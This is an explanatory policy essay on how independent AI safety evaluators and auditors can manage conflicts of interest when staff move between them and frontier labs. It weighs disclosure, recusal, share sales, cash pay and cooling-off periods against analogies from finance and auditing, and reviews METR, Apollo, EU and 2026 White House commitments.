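The lab knows when it has hired one of the evaluator's staff, so the evaluator could require the lab to report any such hire as a condition of each assessment. The evaluator could then ask someone else to recheck that person's recent work. American rating agencies have had a similar duty since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. When an analyst joins a company after helping to rate it within the past year, the agency must check whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating. This rule lets people change jobs freely, and an evaluator could adopt it without waiting for a law. But the review catches mistakes only after publication, and the reviewer needs access to the same confidential material.

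*Recusal* means stepping aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest. It would be most useful from the moment an evaluator starts discussing a job with a lab, because the rating analysts favoured their future employers before they moved. It causes little disruption if the talks last a few weeks and others can take over.

Requiring people to step aside because of a past job excludes more expertise. Suppose an evaluation organization has eight staff who used to work at frontier labs: four at Anthropic, two at OpenAI and two at DeepMind. If nobody may assess a former employer, four can still assess Anthropic and six can assess each of the other labs. If nobody who has worked at any of the labs may assess any of them, the organization has no one left with inside experience. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a study of evaluators who work inside labs, describes such a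 blanket exclusion as both impractical and undesirable. It places more emphasis on disclosing and managing conflicts in proportion to their seriousness.

Recusal also doesn't prevent informal influence. A former Anthropic researcher who doesn't work on the Anthropic assessment can still tell colleagues over lunch that the lab's safety team is excellent. The researcher may be right, and the evaluator may have hired them partly for that knowledge.

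### Selling shares and paying in cash

If evaluators must sell all their shares in a lab, they no longer gain when a favourable report raises the share price. This rule is worth applying even to people who left the lab years ago, because their shares can keep their value long after their loyalty fades. Sellers give up any later rise in the price and sometimes owe tax. Shares in a private company may also be hard to sell without the company's consent, and the obvious substitute then is recusal.

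A lab could likewise pay its own safety staff in cash of equal value. Cutting their pay instead might lead some to leave, judging by what happened on Wall Street. Reforms in the early 2000s tried to stop banks from rewarding research analysts for helping to win investment-banking business. Those rewards had been a large part of the best analysts' pay. According to a Cato Institute summary of *Regulations and brain drain* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2019), the share of star analysts at investment banks who left rose from 5.1% before the rules to 11.8% afterwards, and stars were more likely than other analysts to leave research.

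The study covers 1995 to 2007, when finance was also changing in other ways, but it supports the worry that lower pay would drive people out of safety jobs. Paying the full value in cash is expensive for a company that would rather pay in shares, and it doesn't address the problem of an evaluator who hopes to join the lab.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period, or cooling-off period, requires a gap between judging a company and working for it. The usual model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under the act, an accounting firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. The act disqualifies the accounting firm but doesn't stop the person from taking the job, so a company that hires a recent auditor into one of those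 posts has to find a new accounting firm.

This works because public companies must have an audit. An AI lab could use the same rule to get rid of a critical evaluator. If Anthropic hired the person who led METR's review of its models, METR would have to stop reviewing Anthropic for a year, and Anthropic might not have to find another evaluator. The rule would be safer if labs always had to have an outside evaluator, or if only the colleagues who had worked closely with that person had to step aside.

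The SEC bars former senior officials from appearing before it on behalf of clients for one year. But the Project On Government Oversight points out that they may still advise colleagues and clients behind the scenes. A similar rule for AI evaluators would have the same weakness, because a former evaluator's knowledge of how evaluators think is probably more useful to a lab than their ability to meet with them.

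A year may also be too short. Emery and Faccio, in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, mapped the careers of 420,153 people in top jobs at 12,869 firms and found that firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left an agency within the past two years. Winning a contract differs greatly from getting a favourable safety report, so this is only weak evidence that connections stay valuable for more than a year.

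Longer waiting periods between jobs make it harder to recruit. A young researcher may take a job at an evaluator partly because it could lead to a lab, and labs pay so much that losing that option for a year is a real loss. Tabakovic and Wollmann found clear signs of leniency among patent examiners, but caution that their results alone don't justify such rules, which could keep talented people out of the patent office and give examiners less reason to work hard. deHaan and colleagues add that if the SEC closed its revolving door, it would probably have to pay more or accept weaker applicants.

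Kempf suggests a narrower ban, covering only companies that the analyst has recently rated. At Moody's this would have allowed most moves, since only 13% of analysts joined a prestigious bank whose securities they had personally rated. It would restrict AI evaluators more. METR has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so someone who had worked on all of them couldn't join any of the five for a year. The ban would be less severe if each person assessed only one or two labs, but a small evaluator can't always divide its staff that way.

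A waiting period for people moving from a lab to an evaluator would have a different drawback. Joe Benton knows how Anthropic's safety work was organised in August 2026, and that knowledge will be less useful a year later because labs change so quickly. An evaluator that kept such people away from their old employers for a year would lose much of the benefit of hiring them. However, people who move may still be friends with their former colleagues, and nobody has measured whether this makes them lenient evaluators.

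Enforcement would also be difficult. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from taking another job, so an evaluation organization there probably couldn't hold its staff to a promise not to work for labs. It could instead ask a lab to wait before putting a former employee of the organization in charge of dealing with outside assessors, and could stop working with any lab that refused.

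Evaluators can also rotate their staff between labs, so nobody spends years with the same company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that new people need time to learn each lab's systems and that an evaluator may not have enough staff to rotate. It suggests that colleagues who don't work inside the lab could periodically review the findings instead. Of these measures, a second review may suit a small field best, because it guards against leniency without keeping anyone out of a job.

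### What the policies of 2026 cover

METR's rules deal mainly with money. It now refuses donations from any employee of a frontier lab, which is stricter than the rule it described to Transformer in March. Its conflict-of-interest policy, as summarised on its website, is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments. The summary doesn't cover past or future employers, but the details are in a longer policy. How METR treats past employers matters in practice because Josh Engels has joined its technical staff from DeepMind, a company it has assessed.

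Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, takes the opposite approach to payment and generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo promises not to accept payment that depends on the result, or other grants and investments from these companies. Anyone with a financial interest in a company cannot take part in evaluating it. The published norms contain no rule about staff moves, so they would allow a researcher who left OpenAI last month and sold their shares to evaluate OpenAI's models, as well as one who hoped to join OpenAI next month.

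Apollo's reliance on fees may not be worse than METR's reliance on donations, because a fee agreed in advance doesn't depend on the verdict. The evaluator still wants the next contract, much as a METR employee may want to keep access. Under either policy, the labs can still choose who assesses them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in requiring outside checks. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter commits them to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their most capable models. A company can skip this testing if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. It then has to account for the extra uncertainty. The code doesn't set a waiting period for people who move between labs and evaluators. If governments added one, it might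 leave so few qualified evaluators that more companies could skip outside testing because they couldn't find anyone suitable.

The newest commitments come from the White House. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed what *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In early December they agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety, both by 31 December. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by 31 January 2027.

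Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the agreement sets no date by which the auditors must finish. None of the deadlines the White House published covers who may work for an auditor, where its staff worked before, or how soon they may join the company they audit. A firm founded last year by former OpenAI employees could apparently audit OpenAI.

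Six companies looking for auditors in the same month will also compete for the few qualified people, many of them current or former lab staff. A strict waiting period introduced now could leave some audits to people who have never seen how a frontier model is built. Requiring auditors to disclose past employers and talks about future jobs would be much easier to introduce.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering making the accord binding. If it does, the administration could borrow from the SEC's rules for financial auditors, which define the financial, employment and business relationships that compromise an auditor's independence.
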